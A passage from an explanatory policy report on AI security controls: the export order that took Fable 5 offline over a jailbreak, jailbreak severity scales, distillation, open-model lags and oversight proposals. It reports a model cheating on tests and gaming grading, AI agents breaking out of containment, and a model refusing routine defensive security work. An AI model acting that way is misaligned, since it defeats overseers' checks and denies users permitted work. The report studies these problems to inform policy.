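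Their silence mattered more because the Pentagon and Anthropic had already clashed. Without the evidence, outsiders could not tell whether the June order was a security decision or a punishment. In March, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Rasser says an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, though his criticism of the process does not depend on it.

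### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter. In such a letter, BIS, the Commerce Department's export office, privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, starting immediately. BIS usually controls a technology by publishing a rule, often after public consultation. The government had used "is informed" letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

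Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing that risk. But the firm calls the order's worldwide scope unprecedented, because the regulation concerns particular countries while the order covered every foreigner.

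The government also needed the "deemed export" rule to reach foreigners inside the United States. If an American engineer gives controlled technology to a foreign colleague in Texas, the transfer counts as an export to the colleague's home country. The rule applies only when someone *releases* technology or source code, so the dispute is about whether a person who gets an answer from a hosted model has received any of the model's technology.

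Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might have wanted to control, and export law fits them unequally.

| What the government might control | How well export law fits | Who would lose access |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Well, because the weights are the technology itself | Foreign employees who work with the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Arguably, if an answer contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item | Foreign users who ask for such help, if filters work |
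| Any use of the hosted model | Poorly, because the user never receives the model | Every foreign user |

The letter named the two models and, as Anthropic described it, covered all foreign access. That put it in the bottom row, where the government's case is weakest.

Its best argument there concerns distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. A foreign company could extract some of the model's abilities this way without seeing the weights. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this, so it would have difficulty denying the danger.

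Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because of how the regulations treat ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source from it. It is therefore hard to see why the chance of distillation should make answering a question a release. BIS also said in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release.

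Past practice also favours Anthropic. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions since, and BIS still had them on its website in June. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. That suggests its members thought BIS lacked this power, although legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm powers an agency already claims.

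The government could have argued instead, using the middle row, that dangerous answers are themselves technology. But the letter did not identify particular answers or the controlled items they would help anyone build. Sanctions law would not have been an easy alternative either. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the emergency-powers statute behind them exempts "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers.

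Three days after the letter, before its text was public, Rozenshtein thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework. The published text weakened the government's case. The order was probably lawful as applied to employees who handled the weights, but probably not as applied to most of the people who lost access. BIS's November rule on remote computing does not settle the question, because its licence requirement applies to the chips in a data centre, not the models people use there.

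### The suit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued the US government over the export curbs on 23 June. It had built its product around Fable 5, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", arguing that no court could give back the time it was losing to competitors.

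Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under both the export statute and the emergency-powers statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said the government could do the same to OpenAI or any other company.

The court never ruled on these claims. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. BIS's reading of the law therefore remains untested, and BIS could send a similar letter at any time. A future case might also end without a ruling, because litigation takes months and a developer losing sales every day has good reason to settle within weeks, even if its legal case is strong.

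### The new filter and its cost

To release Fable 5 again, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the answers are not detailed enough to help an attacker. When the filter blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8.

The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic has not published the rate, but even a low one can mean blocking far more harmless requests than attacks, because so few users are attackers. Suppose Fable 5 receives a million requests a day and 100 of them use the technique. The filter stops 99 of these. If it also wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the other requests, about 5,000 harmless requests fail, or roughly 50 for every attack it stops.

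That trade-off could be worthwhile if each attack might disable a power station. But if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, attackers stopped by the filter can get the same help elsewhere, so the filter adds little security to justify its drawbacks. One drawback is that it hinders defenders. Security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 refused routine defensive work, and CyberScoop expected the change to make this worse.

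CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. So one part of the department apparently thought highly of safeguards that another part had treated as too weak to leave in place. It is unclear whether anyone independent had validated Amazon's finding before the letter went out. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes an outside test in late July that found no universal jailbreak for the restored Fable 5 but found cheap ones for two rival models.

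Anthropic also promised the government more access. Officials will be able to test important new models and their safeguards before a broad release, and Anthropic will provide staff and compute to help. The company will also tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response.

### A shared scale for jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed one when it restored the model, and in July it published a fuller draft called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below.

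Assessors score a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily attackers can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can get hold of it. The sum of these four scores sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise the level if the scores understate the danger, for instance because there is no quick fix, but they cannot lower it. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, assessors stop scoring and rate it CJS-0.

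Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have scored far higher than one that does so now, when every security scanner can detect it.

The scale would have narrowed the argument over the Amazon finding. On Anthropic's account, the technique gave attackers nothing new and would be rated CJS-0, while on Sacks's account the first score would be high. Testers could have investigated the difference by giving the same tasks to other models and checking whether the technique also unlocked harder tasks. Anthropic benefits from a scale that would apparently put its own incident at the lowest level, but CNAS, writing while Fable 5 was still offline, also recommended testing a reported jailbreak against other companies' models.

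As the table shows, CNAS's version differs in one useful way, by distinguishing jailbreaks that work only in a single exchange from those that also work when a model carries out a long task by itself. This distinction matters more as people give models more independence.

| Question about the jailbreak | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it add to attackers' existing tools? | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
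| How many kinds of task does it work on? | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| How much effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | No separate score |
| How easily can others obtain it? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Does it work in long, independent tasks? | No separate score | No separate score | Depth |

The middle column is the closest thing to an adopted standard. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, released version 1.0 of its own framework, which scores each factor from zero to three. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it as strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but could not confirm whether Anthropic helped write it. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying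 on the framework before then. Kumari's *Explained* describes it as a common method for developers and security researchers, so it would not bind an official deciding whether to send another letter.

Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools also has a weakness that further comment is unlikely to fix. If several companies release powerful models with poor safeguards, dangerous abilities become widely available, and a jailbreak of any one model then scores low. The score is a fair measure of how much one company's failure adds to the danger but a poor measure of the total danger, which a government would need to track separately.

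Researchers also need somewhere to report jailbreaks. Amazon's report went from a chief executive to a cabinet secretary, a route few researchers could use. Most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Anthropic has since opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers may report the same technique to other companies. Anthropic does not pay for these reports, and the channel does not cover biological or chemical risks.

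### Remedies between a patch and a shutdown

Even with an agreed score, the Commerce Department would have needed a milder remedy. CNAS suggests matching the response to the severity of the jailbreak. The government could start by asking for a repair, then require broader changes to the safeguards, then limit the model to users with verified identities, and cut off public access only in the worst cases. It could also help likely victims strengthen their systems.

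Export law offered few of these steps. It controls who may receive something, so it is better suited to keeping a model from foreigners than to getting a filter repaired. The order restricted access by nationality, but Anthropic could not check nationality, so the order became a ban on everyone. An official could have learned this before signing by asking Anthropic how it would comply.

Narrower orders were possible. The Commerce Department could have restricted access from the countries its regulation names, though some users would have disguised their location. It could also have given Anthropic a deadline for a repair and ordered a shutdown only if the company missed it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control based on technical thresholds, so that every developer would know in advance which abilities worry the government.

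Advance notice would have helped Anthropic respond to the order as well as plan for it. The letter did not give the company the evidence, so it had to work out which finding it was answering. Officials also did not say what would be enough to end the order. Anthropic said it supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process grounded in technical facts. Its support for such a power predates the loss of its product, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for one days before the letter arrived.

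Rasser, who wants a new agency for such cases, adds that the lack of a process let one company's unvalidated claim decide what happened to another company's product. Amazon had no obvious motive to exaggerate, since it invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, but a rival might have one. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, called the episode "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He pointed out that the office that stopped Fable 5 was also allowing sales of advanced chips to China.

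### The case for acting first

The administration's defenders can reply that all of this takes time. If the public could reach Mythos 5's hacking abilities, as officials may have believed, anyone who found the same route could have used them before a hearing took place, and nobody can take back a flaw that a model has already revealed. The letter worked within hours. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic had a stronger filter, the government had promises of earlier access, and the industry had begun work on a severity scale. The voluntary review had no power to compel these changes.

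Some of that credit is doubtful. Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years, and it says its promises partly reflect that earlier work. The new filter was a direct response to the Amazon finding, but a request with a deadline might also have produced it. The two sides dispute whether Anthropic would have complied with such a request.

The Commerce Department could also have acted quickly without secrecy. It could have ordered a shutdown that Friday evening, attached Amazon's report, and promised to decide within a week whether to continue it. The FRONTIER Act follows this pattern, but under its timetable the Secretary might not have decided until day 40, and Anthropic had Fable 5 back on day 19. The bill would have protected Anthropic mainly by requiring an imminent catastrophic risk before any shutdown order. A jailbreak that gave attackers only what weaker models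 already offered would not have met that standard.

The order may also affect who reports the next jailbreak. Amazon reported a finding, which led to the worldwide withdrawal of a model that its own cloud business sold. Another partner in that position might tell only the developer, or say nothing until the developer has fixed the fault.

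## How adversaries respond to a combination of controls

Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocked one way of misusing one model. Someone who still wants help with an attack can look for another way past the filter or download a different model that has none. If a model has a filter, an identity check and a monitoring system, an attacker has to get past all three. But an adversary who can try smuggling chips, renting them or copying a rival's model needs only one of these to work.

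### Routes and barriers

The numbers in this part are illustrative. Suppose a foreign company can gain an AI capability by smuggling chips for $500 million, renting remote compute for $300 million, or training a copy of an existing model on that model's answers for $100 million. It will choose the cheapest route, so the capability costs it $100 million.

| Situation | Smuggling | Renting | Copying | Company's cost |
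|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $500m | $300m | $100m | $100m |
| Smuggling costs twice as much | $1,000m | $300m | $100m | $100m |
| Only copying becomes dearer | $500m | $300m | $400m | $300m |
| Copying and renting become dearer | $500m | $600m | $400m | $400m |

Making chips more expensive has no effect while copying is still the cheapest route. Raising the price of copying by $300 million adds only $200 million to the company's cost, because the company switches to renting. A control on renting would achieve nothing by itself, but it adds another $100 million once copying is expensive. This counts as synergy on del Rio and Howlett's scale. An agency that watches only one route can easily misjudge its own success, since smuggling might fall because customs officers have become better at catching it or because copying has become cheaper.

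If two barriers each stop 90 per cent of attempts and fail independently, 1 per cent get through. If a shared flaw, such as one stolen administrator's password, also defeats both barriers 5 per cent of the time, the share that gets through rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6 per cent. Adding a third barrier with the same flaw would reduce that share only to 5.1 per cent. Making the flaw rarer, so that it defeats the original two barriers 1 per cent of the time, would reduce the share to about 2 per cent.

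Even this calculation overstates the defender's protection, because it assumes the flaw causes failures at random. An adversary who finds the flaw can exploit it every time and tell others about it.

Controls are less likely to share a flaw if they depend on different things. Ansari finds that retraining a model can remove controls inside it, such as trained refusals, while controls on the platform that hosts it can remain in place. A trained refusal and an account check therefore make a better pair than two kinds of refusal training. Both fail if the model's weights are published, because users can then retrain the model and run it outside the platform.

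### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is common and often legitimate. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Rivals can also use it without permission, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the copy may gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. A model trained on harmless answers about programming might also learn skills useful for hacking.

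In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. By September, Anthropic's count of suspicious exchanges had reached nearly 200 million. The two counts cover different sets of companies, and better detection would also raise the total, so copying may not have grown twelvefold. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model.

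American developers then made copying harder. In October, Anthropic said new safeguards had made distillers extract 90 to 99 per cent less of Claude's reasoning, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI reports that simulated attacks on its models' hidden reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. These are large improvements in protecting the models' reasoning, but a rival may still learn a good deal from ordinary answers.

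If the cost of copying rose in proportion to Anthropic's figures, the $100 million in the example would become at least $1 billion. Only the first $200 million of that increase would matter, because beyond that point renting compute would be cheaper.

Adversaries have looked for other routes. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* carries a Reuters report in which an anonymous source says Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. So one developer's defences may mainly send copiers to its competitors. Foreign companies have also bought logs of other people's conversations with American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The accounts behind those conversations are genuine, so banning fake accounts does not stop the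 trade.

Copying models through distillation had already become harder when the November rule on remote computing arrived. The Reuters sources say that better defences against distillation had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and that the rule could push its release into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The company is trying harder to rent chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

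This is the best real example of two controls working together, though the evidence comes from anonymous accounts and the projects might have run late anyway. Z.ai also kept releasing models. In late November it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

A company building a flagship model from scratch may, however, need both compute and distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that the first phase of training needs a great deal of compute, while distillation mostly helps with later refinement. The company's total cost is then the lowest cost of the first phase plus the lowest cost of the second, so controls on compute and on distillation would each raise it, even without the other.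 An update to an existing model can skip the first phase, so defences against distillation should slow updates sooner and chip controls should slow flagships more.

### How far open models trail

Most adversaries can instead wait for a company to publish the weights of a good enough model, which is much cheaper than any of these routes because the company has already spent the $100 million. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean financial institutions this autumn with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

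How long adversaries have to wait depends on how far open models trail closed ones. CAISI estimates this with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θ and each task j has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θi − δj))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then looks for the date when American models reached the same ability. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro gave that model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

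CAISI's later estimates for GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, appear in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested both models on hacking alone, in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Open model | Tester | What the tests covered | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields, including hacking, software and mathematics | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
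| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

For most of 2025, UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking, so that gap seems to have narrowed. The overall trend is less clear. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that in May, CAISI's chart showed the gap between American and Chinese models widening, while an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis showed it fairly steady.

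A model that is only months behind can also be much less capable, because progress comes in jumps. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a closed model from April that the company considered too dangerous for general release, scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent two months later. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better in July but never achieved the most serious kind of attack in 41 attempts, whereas the strongest models averaged 20 successes, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

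Then the gap closed quickly. In August, Z.ai reported 54 per cent on ExploitBench for GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 with more refinement. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* notes that nobody had independently verified the company's results. But the House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's September report that the model builds complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The committee concludes that a safe six-month lead no longer exists in cybersecurity. Its report is a political document that argues for action against Chinese AI, and one kind of hacking is narrow evidence for that conclusion. Even so, defenders would be unwise to plan on having more than about five months.

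### What the lag means for withholding a model

The lag determines how long a head start defenders get from a withheld model. If vetted defenders use the model to repair 10 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, for example, they will have repaired 34 per cent after four months and 57 per cent after eight. Withholding the model therefore helps much more when the lag is longer, but it helps little if defenders lack access to it or do not install the repairs.

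The lag also gives a developer a reason to revisit its restrictions. If an equally capable open model appears after five months, keeping the closed one from the public for a year mostly inconveniences honest users for the last seven months. By then, those users may also be paying more than attackers. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek's model. Restrictions may still be justified if the closed model can do dangerous things that the open one can't, so the developer should compare the models on the specific abilities that worried it, not on their average scores.

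Published estimates of the lag may not apply well to a withheld model, because most count from the release of a closed model that the public could use and rivals could therefore copy. Withholding a model from the public should make it harder to distil and might lengthen the lag. GLM-5.3 apparently caught up with a withheld model in about five months, which is discouraging, but Anthropic says Z.ai tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Catching up might have taken longer without those attempts.

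Developers of open models can also delay publication. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for security checks that it expected to take about two weeks, and planned to offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users. The delay gave defenders a little time, but the verification is hard to enforce once the weights are public.

### Moving somewhere more lenient

Companies can also respond to a control by moving their operations, but this works only if the control depends on where those operations are. A company that moved its laboratory from Paris to Dubai would still have to comply with the EU's AI Act if it kept its European customers. Renting from Europe instead of Asia does not exempt Moonshot from the American rule on remote computing, because that rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters. Moonshot could still benefit from the move because Europe may have more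 chips to rent. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending servers to the four South-East Asian countries covered by the new licence requirement, and Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

Nvidia's reported halt also affects customers in those four countries with no connection to China. Closing a route through a third country commonly has this effect, since suppliers may find it easier to stop selling there than to check every buyer.

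Controls can also lead customers to switch models. After the June order against Anthropic, President Macron warned that American companies would suffer if Washington could switch off their models overnight. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, and low prices probably explain much of that share. But when a customer switches from an American developer's service to a downloaded model, the developer can no longer monitor that customer's use, and later orders to the developer won't affect it.

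### When firms aim at the measure

A company that cannot avoid a rule may comply in a way that defeats its purpose. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." A test score may be a good guide to safety while nobody has a reason to raise it. Once a release depends on the score, developers will look for the easiest way to raise it, which may not be to make the model safer.

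Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* how such a reward can do harm even if nobody cheats. In a simple version of their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, t1 and t2, which pay b1 and b2 per unit. The worker chooses the efforts that maximise:

b1·t1 + b2·t2 − C(t1 + t2)

The cost C depends only on total effort, so the worker puts all of it into the better-paid task. If nobody can measure the second task, its reward b2 has to be zero, and any reward for the first draws all effort away from the second. If neither task is rewarded, a worker who is willing to do some work anyway will divide it as the employer asks. So when both tasks are essential, it can be best for the employer not to reward the measurable one.

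A law that rewards high test scores can reduce protection if it draws staff away from looking for unlisted dangers. Suppose a company has five people preparing its model for required tests and five looking for dangers that nobody has listed. Suppose also that protection is the product of the two numbers, 25, because each kind of work is of little use without the other. After the law passes, the company moves three people to the tests and hires two more for them. Protection falls to 10 × 2, or 20, even though the team has grown from ten people to twelve.

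The required tests are still worth keeping, because without them competing AI companies might neither run those tests nor look for unlisted dangers. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so that a strong reward for one does not draw effort away from the other. In AI governance, developers could run the required tests while a government body or an independent assessor looked for unlisted dangers.

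There is good evidence that AI companies adapt to how their models are measured. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular ranking site before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be about two standard deviations above the average. A company that publishes only its best result can therefore look better without improving its models.

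Government tests in 2026 found a similar pattern. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind American models, but CAISI estimated that it was eight months behind. The model scored 5 points below Claude Opus 4.6 on a public set of software problems and 16 points below it on a software test that CAISI had built and kept private. DeepSeek may have trained towards the public tests or reported only those that favoured its model. Either would make its published scores a poor basis for a release decision. A regulator can reduce both problems by choosing the tests in advance and keeping some of them private, as CAISI did.

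Models can also exploit a measure without anyone at the company intending it. The security firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly used memorised code after testers had forbidden it. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, and CAISI found leaked solutions and gamed grading in its own evaluations. Models can recognise some tests and behave differently in them, which lowers the detection rate.

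### Whether leaky controls are worth having

Critics can use this to argue that controls with gaps are useless, because adversaries find another route, honest users bear the burden, and rivals learn to manage without American suppliers. Several Chinese companies are indeed turning to domestic chips. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the switch could make China's industry less vulnerable to restrictions later.

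An imperfect control can still be useful if it raises adversaries' costs or delays them. Higher costs exclude poorer adversaries and force richer ones to attempt less, while delays give defenders time to prepare. SBS's *미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄* cites a source who said DeepSeek had internally estimated that a complete block on distillation would leave it nine months behind the best American models, rather than three to six. That would not exclude DeepSeek permanently, but it could double the time defenders have.

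Delay is the stronger of these two arguments when rivals publish their weights. A criminal gang was never going to train its own model, so an extra $200 million in training costs would not change its plans. The gang benefits from whichever company pays for the training and releases the weights. Raising costs therefore protects people from criminals mainly by slowing that company down, and it does nothing about models already in circulation.

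The critics' point about adaptation is harder to answer, since a control might gain time now and lose it later. Suppose chip controls lengthen the lag by three months for two years, and then a stronger Chinese chip industry shortens it by one month for five years, compared with having no controls. On average over the seven years, the controls lengthen the lag slightly. If Chinese chips catch up after one year instead of two, and the later loss lasts six years, the controls shorten the lag on average. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

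Researchers have an unusually good chance to test whether the November rule works, because it affects companies unequally. Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been adapting their systems to Huawei's chips. If the rule works, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall further behind the others in 2027, especially with flagship models. If all four slow down equally, defences against distillation or some other common cause would be a better explanation. Researchers would need to measure each company's lag with private tests, because the companies' own scores could hide the difference.

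They would also need to know the price of each route, since a control matters only if it affects the cheapest one. The prices distillers pay for accounts and logs, and Chinese companies pay to rent chips, would be more informative than the number of smugglers caught. For successive barriers, testers would have to attack the whole set at once, because testing each barrier separately can't reveal a shared flaw.

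The hardest number to find is how much delay would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, GovAI researcher Zilan Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needs to be and finding that nobody had a clear answer. For defence against hacking, at least, part of the answer is measurable, because it depends on how quickly people repair their systems. If hospitals need a year to replace vulnerable equipment, a six-month lag leaves them exposed for the other six months. Extending the lag to nine months would halve that exposure.

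## Coordinating agencies, companies and countries

A longer lag helps a hospital only if somebody warns it which equipment needs repairs and the controls that produce the lag stay in place until the hospital has made them. This depends on chip officials, model developers, government testers and the hospital itself, and nobody is in charge of them all. Mundell's advice to pair each policy with the objective it influences most assumes somebody can do the pairing.

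### What goes wrong when control is divided

Information may not reach the body that could act on it, even inside one company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic found its own cases only after OpenAI's disclosure, when it searched about 141,000 test transcripts. It first counted three break-ins and later a fourth. Sharing information between organisations is even harder, because an agency may classify what it knows, and a company may worry that rivals or a plaintiff's lawyers will read what it hands over.

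The bodies also work at different speeds. The export letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June applied as soon as it arrived. The federal review of new models can last 30 days, and state deadlines for reporting an incident range from 72 hours to 15 days. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' escapes in October but did not plan to open formal proceedings until December or January. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. An investigation can still lead to a fine, but by then customers may be using newer models that it didn't cover.

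Two bodies with the same information may also disagree, and often nobody has the job of deciding between them. A developer could cooperate fully with the NSA's review and then receive an export order from the Commerce Department. The president can overrule either agency, but a company can't predict the outcome. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, cite two legal scholars who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rule-making. Brookings argues that export directives should have to meet the same standards as the rest of AI regulation. That would help within the federal government, but it would not settle disputes with the states, which depend on whether federal law preempts state law, or with Europe, where American officials have no authority.

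### A single review agency

Rasser wants Congress to address all three problems by creating one AI security review agency, built around the Commerce Department's testing centre. He insists that Congress has to provide both a good evaluator and the legal power to act on its findings, which are separate things.

The agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release and publish written findings. If someone reported an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then order a temporary remedy. A full written decision would be due within 30 days. The remedies, much like those CNAS suggests, would range from a patch to an emergency order. Courts could review the result.

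Developers test their own models for months, but Rasser argues that 72 hours would be enough for the agency because it would already have results from the pre-release review and would only have to check one specific claim against them. In June, three days might have been enough to compare Fable 5's answers with those of weaker models, but perhaps not to find out how much further a skilled attacker could take Amazon's technique.

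### Limits that outsiders can check

Another approach is to limit development itself, though the difficult part is choosing what to limit. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier models in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, in Business Standard, reports that the limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better predictors score lower. Developers can measure perplexity during training, so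 a limit could stop a run before the model was finished and ready to test. But later refinement can add abilities without improving prediction, so Pachocki presumably wants other measurements too for that reason. He has not proposed a figure or a starting date.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), sets out principles for legislation to limit frontier AI. Diario TI summarises them in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain ability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei proposes no values for them.

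Both plans depend on honest evidence about what a company is doing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi doubts that auditors will get it from a firm that wants to mislead them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate one of its own. An auditor who saw only the legal version would learn little about how the company makes its decisions.

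### Registers of decisions

Rosenbacke and colleagues first propose a record that a company could start keeping next week without anyone else's agreement. Before each important decision, such as releasing a model or letting agents run, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. Afterwards it would add what happened. A public summary would name the person who decided but not the objectors, so that junior staff could object without suffering for it.

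For each new model, the company would also publish how long it took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope an outside body had set beforehand. Reviewing a model need not be quicker than building it, but a widening gap would suggest that the company was training new models before anyone had dealt with the problems found in the last one.

A register would have helped in May, when nobody was clearly responsible for a warning sign. But it gives nobody outside the company any power, and the proposal describes publication as only a start. The next step would be a contract that lets an outside supervisor stop certain actions, such as a training run above a stated size. All participating laboratories would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so that no company paid its own supervisor. Legislation would come last. Banking supervision developed in roughly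 this order. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's clearing house examined its member banks and expelled those that failed.

### Institutions that control access to chips

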